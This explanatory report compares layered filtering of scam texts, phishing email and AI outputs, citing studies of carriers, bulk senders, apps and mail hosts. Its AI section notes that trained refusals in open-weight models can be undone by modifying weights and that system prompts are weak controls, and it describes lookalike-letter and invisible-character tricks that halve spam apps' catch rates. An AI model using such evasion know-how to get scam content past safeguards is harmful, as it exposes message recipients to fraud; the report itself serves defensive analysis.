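# Layered filtering of texts, email and AI outputs: what each layer catches and where AI moderation should sit

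## Who can filter a text, an email or an AI output on its way to a person?

Layered filtering means checking messages for harm at several points between the sender and the reader, usually with a different company in charge of each point. A layer is any point where a party can inspect an item and stop it. Mobile networks and email hosts use layered filtering against spam and phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank, a courier or a public body to get money or personal data. Phishing by text message is called smishing. The output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model often passes through several companies too. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds a product on it, and a fourth may carry the result by email or text.

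The party filtering at a given layer may be able to refuse a sender from the start, block a single item, move it to a spam folder, attach a warning, or suspend the sender's account. Few parties can do all of these, and what each can do depends largely on what it can see.

### A scam text

Suppose a fraudster wants to text ten thousand people that a parcel is being held until they pay a small fee, with a link to a fake payment page. Businesses that send this many texts usually use a bulk sender, a company whose programming interface lets a customer's software submit messages. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026), a statement of new rules from the British communications regulator, describes how scammers gain access by impersonating a legitimate business when they sign up or by taking over a real business's existing account.

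The first chance to stop the parcel text therefore comes before anyone has written it. The bulk sender can ask for proof of identity and company registration, check whether the customer's internet address fits the texts' destination, and turn the customer away. Business texts can show a name instead of a number, such as "HMRC" for the British tax authority. The bulk sender can refuse a false name, and some companies keep lists of protected names to prevent impersonation.

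Once the account is open, the bulk sender can monitor the texts sent through it. Twilio, an American bulk sender, filters its customers' texts with methods that can range from a fixed list of prohibited terms to machine-learning systems that adapt to the messages, according to its *How Does Message Filtering Work?*. When Twilio blocks a text, the customer sees it marked as undelivered, with an error code, and still pays for it. Twilio can also suspend the whole account for spam, fraud or signs of a hijacking. Texts already in the queue are then not sent, according to Twilio's *30002*.

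One or more aggregators, wholesalers that arrange delivery in large volumes, may sit between the bulk sender and the mobile network. More than thirty had a direct connection to a British mobile operator in May 2024, and Ofcom found at least 500 other companies passing messages to them. An aggregator can block texts, and its contracts usually let it cut off a company that passes on fraud. But it sees less the further it is from the original customer. Two steps away, it sees neither the identity checks nor the pattern of activity on the account, and a scammer can look for an entry point where the checks are weak.

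The text then reaches the carrier, the mobile network operator that delivers it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage. A message centre stores the text, queries a register for the recipient's routing information, and forwards the text. The recipient's carrier often routes incoming texts through its own platform, where an SMS firewall checks for faked sender names, inconsistent routing data, unusual volumes and batches of similar messages. Carriers also increasingly scan the wording, and suspicious phrases, links or phone numbers can trigger a block or a warning label. In the United States and Canada, carriers combine such signals into a cumulative score for each message, according to Twilio's *SMS Carrier Filtering in the United States and Canada*.

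British network operators that use such blocking tools currently do so voluntarily. Ofcom will require operators to block texts containing reported scam links and numbers, from January 2027 for texts between individuals and from July 2027 for business texts.

A carrier that blocks a text normally tells the bulk sender. Twilio warns that in rare cases the carrier may instead report the text as delivered, to keep spammers from working out how its filter operates. A delivery log may therefore include texts that were blocked.

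Texts that get past the earlier filters reach the phone's messaging app. Apple's *View and recover spam messages on your iPhone* describes a filter that runs on the phone and is on by default in iOS 26. It puts the parcel text in a spam folder without a notification, and the owner cannot reply or open the link until they move the text to the inbox. Apple (2025) also added an optional folder for messages from unknown senders. On Android, Google can prevent delivery, hide the text in a spam folder, show a warning, or suspend a sender who breaks its terms. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* introduces a warning that appears when a conversation with a stranger starts to resemble a scam and offers to report and block the sender.

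In *Commercial Anti-Smishing Tools and Their Comparative Effectiveness Against Modern Threats*, Timko and Rahman (2023) also divide the chain into bulk senders, carriers and apps. They treat everything inside the carrier's network as a single filter because carriers do not usually publish how their security works.

Some texts bypass some of the companies that could filter them. A fraudster with a SIM farm, a device that typically holds tens or hundreds of SIM cards, sends from ordinary mobile numbers without using a bulk sender, so it falls to the carrier to limit how many texts each card can send. An SMS blaster, a fake base station, can reach phones without going through the carrier's protections. RCS, the internet-based successor to SMS, bypasses the traditional message centre. Google end-to-end encrypts RCS chats between users of its app, so the messages are readable only on the participants'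 phones.

### An email

Suppose the fraudster emails the same parcel notice to someone at a university. If he rents a sending service, such as Amazon SES, that service is the first layer. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS can place an account under review, during which the customer can keep sending while fixing the problem, or it can pause the account's sending altogether. One trigger is the bounce rate, the share of emails that fail permanently, for example because the address does not exist. AWS opens a review at 5% and may pause the account at 10%. Spam complaints also count. When a reader presses "report spam", the company that hosts the mailbox can pass the complaint to AWS.

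The sending server next looks up which machine accepts mail for the university's domain. If the university has hired a filtering service such as Proofpoint or Barracuda, the domain's public directory entry points to that service. The service screens the email for spam, may rewrite its links and open its attachments in isolation to see what they do ("detonation"), and forwards what it accepts to the mailbox host (Rao, Liu and colleagues, *Unfiltered*, 2024).

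The directory entry lists where to deliver mail, but a sender can ignore it. An attacker who works out which company hosts the university's mailboxes can send mail straight to that host and skip the filtering service, unless the university has configured the host to accept mail only from the service's addresses.

The mailbox host has filters of its own. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* gives the order for one large host:

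1. A connection filter checks the sender's reputation and rejects most spam on that basis.
2. A malware scan sends infected messages to quarantine, a holding area that by default only administrators can open.
3. The customer's own mail rules apply.
4. A content filter sorts the message into grades that run from bulk mail to high-confidence phishing. The worst grade always goes to quarantine, while the organisation can choose the junk folder for milder ones.

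Microsoft can also purge a harmful message after delivery, so the inbox is not quite the end of the chain.

Google requires anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google may temporarily rate-limit senders who fail to authenticate, reject their mail or send it to spam, and has been tightening enforcement since November 2025.

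### An AI answer

Finally, suppose the fraudster asks a writing assistant for a persuasive message about an unpaid parcel fee. The business that offers the assistant is the deployer. It built the assistant on a model that it accesses through a platform, a company that hosts models and sells access to them. The company that trained the model is the model provider. One firm may have several of these roles.

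An AI provider has two main methods of control, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can place filters around the model that check prompts going in and responses coming out. A filter may itself be an AI model, called a guard model, that is separate from the one writing the answer. Refusal has no real counterpart in the phone network, where the carrier handles only texts that somebody else has already written.

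If the provider's layers let the answer through, it passes to the platform, which can run its own checks where the technical set-up allows and can stop serving a deployer who breaks its terms. The deployer can then filter the answer before displaying it, show a warning, or close the user's account. The deployer can also steer the model beforehand through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with each request. A system prompt is a weak barrier on its own, and Rescorla cites advice from OWASP, a software-security organisation, against relying on it as a security control.

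The fraudster now pastes his wording into a bulk sender's interface. The AI output is now the scam text of the first example, and the bulk sender, the carrier and the phone can each filter it. Here they are distribution channels, services that carry an AI output onward to other people. A channel has access to the finished message but not the request that produced it, and Rescorla argues that much malicious AI-generated content cannot be reliably detected. Sometimes no person handles the output between the model and the channel. In an AI agent, software around the model carries out the actions specified in the model's output, which can include operating other services on the user's behalf.

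Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it without the provider's filters. Rescorla adds that a user can undo the trained refusals fairly easily by modifying the weights. If a fraudster runs a model this way, the provider, platform and deployer can't filter its output, and the distribution channel is the first outside party able to stop the message.

Who the layers protect also varies. They protect the recipients of the parcel text, none of whom want it. When a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, they protect that user. When the user is a fraudster trying to get past the layers, they protect the people he wants to defraud.

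### What one filter stops and what the chain stops

Four rates describe how well such chains work. Take 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts and two layers, the carrier's filter and the phone's. The figures here are invented. If each filter could examine all 100 harmful texts, the results would be these:

| | Phone filter would stop | Phone filter would miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carrier filter stops | 40 | 20 |
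| Carrier filter misses | 10 | 30 |

A layer's catch rate is the share of the harmful items reaching it that it stops. The carrier stops 60 of 100 harmful texts, so its catch rate is 60%. Tested alone, the phone filter would stop 50 of the 100. Behind the carrier, it receives only the 40 texts that the carrier missed and stops 10 of them, so its catch rate falls to 25%. The filter is no worse than before, but the carrier has already stopped the other 40 texts that the filter would have caught.

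A layer's added catch rate is the share it stops of the harmful items that all the other layers would miss. For the phone filter, which comes last, this is the same 25%. For the carrier it is 40%, because the phone filter alone would miss 50 texts and the carrier stops 20 of those. The added catch rate is more useful than the plain catch rate for deciding whether a layer is worth its cost. The residual rate is the share of harmful items that gets past every layer, which is 30% in this example.

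A layer's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly stops. (When an AI model turns down an innocent request, the usual term is false refusal.) If the carrier blocks 2 of the 1,000 harmless texts, or 0.2%, and the phone filter hides 8 of the remaining 998, or 0.8%, the chain loses 1% of the harmless texts. Even this small share matters, because harmless traffic can outnumber harmful traffic many times over. With 100,000 harmless texts and the same 100 harmful ones, the chain would lose about 1,000 harmless texts while stopping 70 harmful ones. That helps explain why Microsoft promises its email customers a false positive ratio below 1 in 250,000, along with a "spam effectiveness" above 99%.

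Security engineers use the term defence in depth for the claim that several imperfect layers protect better than one. Microsoft describes Defender for Office 365 this way, as a stack of four parts that each check for a different type of threat. The claim is hard to dispute, and Ofcom concedes that blocking tools "will never be 100% effective". In the invented example, the carrier alone stops 60 harmful texts, and adding the second filter raises that to 70. The total would have been 80 if the two filters' misses had been unrelated, and the second filter also causes most of the false positives. The value of a further layer therefore has to be measured, and researchers have measured parts of the text and email chains. For AI outputs, the open question is where moderation should sit among the provider, the platform, the deployer and the distribution channel, and how far experience with texts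 and email can help to settle it.

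## How many scam texts does each part of the SMS chain stop?

Over three days in May 2022, Timko and Rahman sent the same 20 scam texts and 20 harmless ones through five bulk senders, five American carriers and ten filtering apps. Their study was the first to compare all three parts of the chain. The best carrier stopped 7 of the 20 scams, and most of the bulk senders and apps stopped none of the other 13.

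### The 2022 experiment

The researchers gathered the scams over two months, mostly through Smishtank, a website they had built for people to submit suspicious texts. A phishing specialist checked 55 texts, and the researchers drew 20 of them at random. Eighteen of the 20 contained a link. In seven, the sender posed as a bank, and in four as a postal service. The 20 harmless texts came from a public collection that dates from 2012.

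When a text fails to arrive, a bulk sender's customer cannot tell who stopped it, because the services do not reveal whether they or the carrier did. The researchers therefore ran three tests and varied one layer in each:

- They sent the texts through all five bulk senders to phones on one carrier, T-Mobile.
- They sent the texts through one bulk sender, Twilio, to phones on all five carriers, with each carrier's default protection switched on.
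- They sent the texts through Twilio to T-Mobile phones, each running one of the ten apps.

Fourteen volunteers returned screenshots of the texts that arrived. A text counted as stopped if it stayed out of the inbox or if the filter identified it as phishing. A warning alone did not count.

| Layer | Company or app | Scam texts in the test | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carrier | T-Mobile | 20 | 7 | 35% |
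| Carrier | MetroPCS, Mint Mobile (each) | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Carrier | AT&T | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Carrier | Verizon | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Bulk sender | SimpleTexting | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Bulk sender | Text-em-all | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Bulk sender | Twilio, SlickText, TextSpot (each) | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| App | Robokiller | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| App | TextKiller | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| App | NomoRobo | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| App | SpamHound | 13 | 2 | 15% |
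| App | Six others (each) | 13 | 0 | 0% |

No carrier blocked a harmless text. MetroPCS and Mint Mobile run on T-Mobile's network, which explains why their results are so close to T-Mobile's.

The rates for bulk senders and apps are based on fewer scams than the rates for carriers. T-Mobile stopped 7 of the 20 scams, so Timko and Rahman judged the other layers only on the 13 it let through. The 61.6% they report for Robokiller is 8 of 13, and their significance tests compare two groups of 13. These rates therefore don't show what each filter would catch alone, and they can't simply be combined into a figure for the whole chain. Robokiller might have caught some of the seven texts that T-Mobile blocked, but it never received them. SimpleTexting handles texts before T-Mobile does, but the study credited T-Mobile with any text that both companies would have stopped.

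Three of the five bulk senders blocked no additional scams. All 20 scams sent through Twilio reached the Verizon phone, so Twilio cannot have stopped any of them, which is slightly stronger evidence than 0 of 13. SimpleTexting and Text-em-all together stopped eight different scam texts, five of which both caught. Text-em-all also blocked 2 of the 20 harmless texts.

The apps that stopped the most scams also stopped the most harmless texts. Robokiller stopped 8 of the 13 remaining scams and all 20 harmless texts, and TextKiller stopped 7 scams and 17 harmless texts, so both stopped a larger share of the harmless texts than of the scams. Robokiller appeared to be hiding texts from unknown numbers, because the texts moved from the spam folder to the inbox once a volunteer saved the sender as a contact. The five scams it let through all linked to websites that had already gone offline. NomoRobo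 was better at telling scams from harmless texts, stopping 5 of the 13 scams and none of the harmless texts.

The sample is tiny, so these catch rates are uncertain. T-Mobile caught 7 of 20 scam texts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. NomoRobo caught 5 of 13, for an interval of 18% to 65%. Verizon caught none, but its interval still extends to about 16%. The finding that no harmless texts were blocked is even weaker evidence, because a carrier that wrongly blocks one in fifty would probably block none in a test of 20.

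The choice of texts also biases the result in both directions. Most of these scams had reached somebody's phone, so they had probably already got past at least one filter and were harder to catch than average. But the people who submitted them had recognised them as scams, which favours the obvious ones. The harmless texts were conversational, and a filter is less likely to wrongly flag these than bank codes or delivery notices.

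Each phone received only 40 texts from a newly opened account, which gave a carrier little chance to notice a mass mailing. The researchers tested the apps only on T-Mobile and did not try every combination of sender, carrier and app.

The experiment is now out of date. Apple's current iPhone software, for example, filters spam by default. Yet *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, cites only Timko and Rahman for the claim that commercial anti-smishing tools are not robust enough. Other researchers have used much larger samples, but each study tested only one or two parts of the chain.

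### Bulk senders block few texts but close accounts

For *Clues in Tweets* (2022), Tang, Mi and colleagues asked ten leading bulk senders for permission to test their filters, and three agreed. The researchers then sent 150 spam texts, half of them fraud and half advertising, to four phones of their own. Two thirds of the texts came from screenshots that people posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2021, and the rest from an older collection. The researchers counted a text as blocked if it didn't arrive within five minutes.

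| Bulk sender | All spam blocked | Fraud blocked | Advertising blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twilio | 6% | 6 of 75 | 3 of 75 |
| ClickSend | 12% | 10 of 75 | 8 of 75 |
| TextMagic | 17% | 18 of 69 | 4 of 67 |

These rates are upper limits because a carrier may have blocked some of the missing texts, or the network may have lost them. TextMagic's totals are smaller because the company halted the test after 136 texts, when a carrier complained.

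All three services blocked fraud more often than advertising, but only TextMagic's gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that the services have a motive to tolerate promotional texts because businesses use them to advertise. Fifty of the 75 fraudulent texts got past all three services, including one that told recipients their internet banking had been disabled and gave a numerical web address for unlocking it.

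Bulk senders can suspend accounts as well as block single texts. In the 2022 experiment, Twilio, SlickText and SimpleTexting all suspended the researchers' accounts within 48 hours, but only after the researchers had sent everything. Carriers normally tell the bulk sender about blocked texts, so a bulk sender that misses a scam may still close the account on the carrier's evidence.

A later test had the same result. According to North Carolina State University's *Study Sheds Light on Shady World of Text Message Phishing Scams*, researchers sent harmless imitations of phishing texts to ten phone numbers, first from a private phone and then through a bulk messaging service. Every text arrived, and the service then banned the account.

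A catch rate measured on a few dozen texts doesn't include the effect of suspending the sender's account a day later. If a fraudster has ten thousand texts to send, that suspension could prevent most of the campaign, provided that it comes before he finishes. How much it prevents also depends on how easily he can open another account. According to the paper on the ten-number test, bulk services that enable phishing advertised openly on LinkedIn, and some scam texts ended in notes such as "route 7", apparently because the senders were testing which delivery routes let their messages through.

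### Apps and filtering services

Tang and colleagues also sent their 150 spam texts to seven messaging apps. The standard apps on Android and the iPhone flagged none of them, because at that time they blocked only specific phone numbers. The three best third-party apps flagged 69% to 73% of the spam texts, but also 38% to 46% of 124 harmless texts.

Two of these apps, VeroSMS and SMS Shield, caught more than 90% of the older spam but only 56% and 63% of the spam from Twitter. An app on the reader's phone can examine the finished text, but its developer may never find out what it missed. VeroSMS told the researchers that Apple's privacy rules prevented it from uploading its users' texts, so it could not retrain its filter on the spam they were receiving.

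Salman and colleagues published the most recent figures in 2026. They set aside 5,000 spam texts and 5,000 harmless ones for testing from a collection of 67,010 texts dated 2012 to 2024. They tested three apps and three filtering services. The services receive a text from a customer's software and return a verdict or a score, and all three were built for text in general, not specifically for SMS. To test the apps, the researchers sent the texts from a newly registered SIM card. The new number had no history, so the apps could detect spam only from the wording.

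| Product | Type | Spam caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mezo | Android app | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | iPhone app | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | iPhone app | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Filtering service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Filtering service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter | Filtering service | 14.6% | 7.9% |

The apps catch far more in this study than most of the apps did in 2022, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Salman and colleagues count all unsolicited texts as spam, including advertising, and no carrier had already removed the texts that are easy to catch. Promotions were the largest group among the texts the apps missed, at 36% or 44% depending on how the researchers pooled the apps' verdicts. The study also leaves out the filters built into Apple's and Google's messaging apps, which are the ones most people have.

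VeroSMS and SMS Shield appear in both studies. Their catch rates barely changed, while their false positive rates fell from around 40% to 13% and 8%. Better software and the choice of harmless texts may each explain part of the fall. The earlier set of harmless texts came from screenshots attached to tweets about spam, and it included delivery notices and one-time passcodes, which look more like scams than ordinary conversation does. OOPSpam's catch rate fell from 91% to 31% between the two studies, which is another reason not to treat these figures as fixed properties of the products.

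Even Mezo's 4.1% false positive rate would be a burden in everyday use. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 texts are spam. Mezo would catch 46 of them and flag 39 of the 950 harmless texts, so almost half the texts in its spam folder would be harmless.

Salman and colleagues next altered the wording of 300 spam texts to see whether small changes would get them past the apps. One method puts a space inside a tell-tale word. Another inserts characters that take up no room on the screen. A third replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". The researchers checked that the invisible characters and the lookalikes survive delivery to real phones. (A fourth trick, reversing the order of characters, did not survive.)

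| App | Unaltered | Space in a word | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |

The best app's catch rate therefore fell by more than half after changes a reader would hardly notice. A catch rate measured on last year's spam overstates how well a filter protects against an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it (an adaptive adversary).

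Better content filters are possible. The researchers trained a language model, BERT, on the rest of their collection, and it caught 98.9% of the test spam with 0.3% false positives. It also caught 910 of 913 texts from Smishtank, the website that supplied most of the scams for the 2022 experiment. Lookalike letters cut its catch rate to 41%, but further training on altered spam, including lookalikes, raised that to 99.5%. When the extra training used two other kinds of alteration instead, the model caught 80% of the lookalike spam, so it works best against alterations it has been trained on.

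Combining different models also helped. Three models together caught 83% of the texts with lookalike letters when any one of them could flag a text, 45% when two had to agree, and 18% when all three had to agree. A delivery chain follows the first rule because any one layer can stop a text, so every layer can also add its own false positives.

Carriers may have caught so few scam texts in 2022, despite the strong clues in their wording, partly because blocking harmless texts by mistake does harm too. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a carrier would block 3,000 of every million harmless texts, and the recipients would have no spam folder in which to find them.

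### What gets past a carrier

Google (2024) describes ordinary scam texting as a business with small returns, because carriers' filters are sophisticated and only "a very small subset of messages" reaches a victim. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which carriers let through between 65% and 100% of the scams.

Both could be right. Google is describing mass mailings, which a carrier can recognise by their volume and repetition as well as their wording. The 2022 experiment used a handful of texts, most of which had already reached a phone once. Settling the matter would require figures for how many scam texts enter and leave a carrier's network, which the carriers hold.

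The closest substitute is a record of customer reports. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, obtained 1.35 million reports that British users made to one large mobile operator between March and July 2024. About 1.2 million of these were about texts, and removing duplicates left 530,555 different texts. The researchers sorted them with keyword searches, a link-checking service and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and checked the results against their own labels for a random sample of 384.

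The researchers classed 40% of the texts as scams, 35% as marketing spam and about 1% as one-time passcodes. They left the remaining 23%, which contained links that no antivirus company had flagged, as unknown.

We can't calculate a catch rate from these figures because they cover only texts that got past the operator's filter and that someone reported, not the texts the filter blocked. They do show what kinds of scam get through. Of the 213,659 scam texts, 78% contained no link. The largest identified group, with 34,949 texts, was the "wrong number" scam, in which a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person and tries to start a conversation. Many of the fake bank texts gave a phone number to call.

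The 78% is probably too high, because a text with an unflagged link went into the unknown group even if it was a scam. Even if every text in that group were a scam, half of all the scams would still have had no link. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that operators may be better at blocking texts with links, or that scammers may have moved to texts without them. Better blocking may have caused the move. A filter can look up a link, whereas a friendly greeting from an unknown number could be genuine.

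Even a link doesn't help a filter much until somebody has identified it as malicious. Seven months after the 2022 experiment, Timko and Rahman ran the 46 links in their full set of scams through VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts from more than 70 security companies. Only 15% of the links had flags from more than five companies.

### How a report changes the filter

The reports in the British study came through 7726, which spells SPAM on a phone keypad. Operators in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and New Zealand run the service. A recipient can forward a suspicious text to 7726, and the operator then asks for the sender's number. Phones can also offer a report button that sends both at once.

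The operator uses the reports to update its detection rules. It can block a reported link wherever it appears, or act against the number that sent it. It can also compute a fingerprint of the text, a short signature used to recognise copies. These measures may stop later copies of the scam before delivery. Ofcom's coming rules will require British operators to block reported links and numbers.

The reporting loop starts only after a scam has reached someone, and scammers respond by changing the sender, the wording or the link. People also report texts that aren't scams. At least 36% of the distinct texts in the British data were marketing or passcodes, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that some people press "delete and report" when they mean to press "delete". An operator that blocked everything its customers reported would soon block legitimate businesses.

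The British data also suggest that reporting a scammer's number does not quickly put it out of use. Half of the numbers that had sent scams were still connected after 48 days. For "Hi Mum" scams, in which the fraudster poses as the victim's child with a new phone, the median was 29 days, compared with 14 days in earlier research on texts that filters had caught. A connected number isn't necessarily still sending scams, and an operator could be blocking its texts without disconnecting it. But different scams relied on different networks, so the researchers concluded that operators write their own filtering rules and do not share them. If so, reporting a scam to one operator may do little to protect another's customers.

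Agarwal and colleagues propose a check for scam texts that ask the victim to call. Telecoms regulators already keep a list of phone numbers belonging to banks and other organisations, which operators use against faked caller identities. When a text claims to come from one of these organisations, the operator could compare the phone number in the text with the list.

### Texts that avoid the carrier's filter

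Apple's iMessage, like RCS, bypasses the operator's SMS filter, so the operator may learn a message's content only if the recipient reports it. Among the roughly 87,000 senders of scam texts in the British reports, 943 are email addresses, which suggests the texts were sent through iMessage or RCS. Most of these addresses sent fake delivery notices. The researchers also found a campaign of more than 44 texts that they linked to "darcula", a service that supplies scammers with ready-made phishing tools.

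The figure of about 1% of senders is probably an undercount, because the operator had not yet connected Apple's report button to its 7726 service and scammers can also use iMessage and RCS from ordinary phone numbers. Agarwal and colleagues expect this traffic to grow as SMS filters improve, and they urge Apple and Google to work with operators to block it.

An SMS blaster, the fake base station mentioned earlier, sends texts to phones without going through the carrier. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, it broadcasts a stronger signal than the real masts nearby, so phones connect to it. It then tries to push each phone down to 2G, an old standard that does not require the network to prove its identity or encrypt its traffic. Once a phone is on 2G, the fraudster can send it a text and choose what appears as the sender, including the name a bank normally uses.

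The carrier's filter catches none of the texts sent from an SMS blaster, because they bypass its network. According to *Week 36*, a warning from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, only filters on the phone, if it has any, can still stop them. Fraudsters have to be near their victims to use a blaster, and some drive one around the same area several times.

Even so, one device can reach many people. Google describes an attack that affected hundreds of thousands of phones with texts posing as a health insurance notice. Toronto police made what they believe are Canada's first arrests for the scheme after an investigation that began in November 2025. iDrop News' *Apple Crime Log* reports that tens of thousands of phones were affected there. In Britain, City of London Police's *Man jailed for role in “SMS Blaster” fraud operation* (2026) reports a conviction in June 2026. A few days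 earlier, the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, had advised its members on detecting the devices in its *FS.67 SMS Blasters Briefing Paper* (2026).

Detection is difficult partly because the operator has no record of texts sent by a blaster. These texts are missing from its counts of both blocked and delivered messages, so it could report an improving catch rate while its customers received more scams.

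## How does email filtering work in stages, and how much gets through?

A mailbox host can stop the fraudster's parcel email at five stages. It can refuse the connection, reject the message if the sender fails an identity check, block it for its wording or links, put it in the spam folder, or remove it after delivery. In *Spamalytics* (2008), the classic study of these stages, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues followed 347.6 million emails for an online pharmacy and counted 28 attempted purchases. Google now says it stops more than 99.9% of spam. But most organisations that pay for an extra filter also accept mail that bypasses it.

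### The five stages

When one mail server connects to another, it identifies itself and gives the sender's and recipient's addresses before it sends the message, so the receiving server can refuse an email without seeing its text. Receiving servers decide mainly on reputation, meaning what the connecting machine has sent before. Many check a blocklist, a shared list of IP addresses that have recently sent spam.

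A network's reputation is a poor way to detect phishing when legitimate senders use the same network. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, traced more than a third of the phishing emails they studied to highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Nearly all the mail from those networks was harmless, so blocking them would stop far more good mail than bad. Other networks sent almost only phishing, but they changed from month to month, so a fixed blocklist would soon be out of date.

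The host next checks whether the email really comes from the domain it names, which is the part of the address after the @. The original mail protocol has no such check, so anyone can put a bank's address on an email. Three standards fill the gap:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail in its name. The receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list.
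- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the owner publishes a policy for mail that fails the SPF and DKIM checks. The policy can ask receiving servers to do nothing, to quarantine the mail or to reject it.

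A fraudulent email can pass DMARC if the fraudster registers a domain that resembles the courier's and authenticates it correctly, or if he sends from a real account that he has taken over. Many legitimate emails, meanwhile, don't pass. In January 2020, 10% of the phishing emails that Luo and colleagues studied passed DMARC, but only 30% of the clean emails did. A host that rejected every email that didn't pass would have stopped 90% of the phishing and 70% of the legitimate mail.

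Many domain owners also set up these standards loosely. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) examined more than 12 million domains and found that 56.5% published an SPF list. About a third of the domains allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send in their name, which makes forgery easier. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty or inadequate records. Two weeks later, the operators had corrected 3.3% of the entries.

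At the third stage, the host examines the message itself. Barracuda, the filtering company that worked with Luo and colleagues, combines clues from the text with information about any link, such as its entry in the internet's domain directory. Other detectors analyse the text and images of the linked page. Attackers respond by varying the wording of each email and placing their fake pages on legitimate websites they have hacked.

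If the host suspects an email but isn't sure enough to block it, it can send it to the spam folder, where the reader can still find it if the filter was wrong. The folder also collects mail that some people would want and others wouldn't. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of mail landing in the Gmail inbox fell from 91% to 82% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The figures come from Validity, a company that helps marketers reach inboxes, and don't measure how much of the diverted mail anyone wanted.

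Finally, the host can remove a harmful email after delivery, which Microsoft calls zero-hour auto purge. This helps only if the reader hasn't clicked yet, but there is often time. In the 2008 study, only about 10% of the people who visited the pharmacy site clicked almost immediately. Most visits came within a day, and a tenth came between a week and a month after the spammers sent the email.

### One spam campaign, stage by stage

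The pharmacy emails came from Storm, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Storm's master servers passed their instructions through intermediate machines. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these machines and altered the instructions on the way, so that the links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the pharmacy site. They sent no spam of their own. They recorded the following over 26 days in March and April 2008:

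| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Share of all targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targeted by the botnet | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Delivered to an inbox | unknown | unknown |
| Led to a visit to the site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Led to an attempted purchase | 28 | 0.0000081% |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the emails. Some of the other three quarters were sent to addresses that did not exist, so that figure is not a catch rate. The researchers used the hijacked computers' delivery reports to estimate the share accepted, and they excluded visits by automated programs, such as those that security companies use to inspect links.

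The researchers could not see into strangers' inboxes, so they added their own test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists. On average, 6.83 of every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, 1.73 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A Barracuda filter at the researchers' department, on slightly more permissive settings than the default, let through 131 per 100,000. The rates were lower in two smaller campaigns that spread Storm's own malware.

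Almost none of the spam reached the inbox at either Hotmail or Gmail, but the two services stopped it at different stages. Hotmail refused to accept most of it, whereas Gmail accepted a significant fraction and later moved it to the spam folder. Measuring only the refusals would therefore have made Gmail's filtering look much weaker than Hotmail's. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services based on one short campaign.

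Filtering outside Gmail was probably much worse. If every mail system had filtered as well as Gmail, about 23,700 of the pharmacy emails would have reached an inbox, and 44% of the people who received them would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. More likely, most visitors used mail systems with weaker filters, though some may have opened the email from a spam folder. The researchers found many small domains with no apparent defence against spam, which together made up a sizeable part of the botnet's targets.

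Blocklists had the same limitation. Of the 40,864 hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist, and most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam. Most domains accepted less mail from a computer once it was listed, but some accepted as much as before, presumably because they did not consult the list.

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. At the reported market price of just under $80 per million emails, the mailing would have cost more than $25,000, so a spammer paying that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, at very little cost per email. They estimate that they saw about 1.5% of the botnet and that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day. Spamming may therefore remain profitable even when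 a filter stops 99.99% of it.

### What Google and Microsoft report now

The large mailbox hosts publish some results, but they choose what to count. The 99.9% figure comes from Google's October 2023 announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, which also says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Even if that is 99.9% of all unwanted emails, about 15 million a day still reach an inbox.

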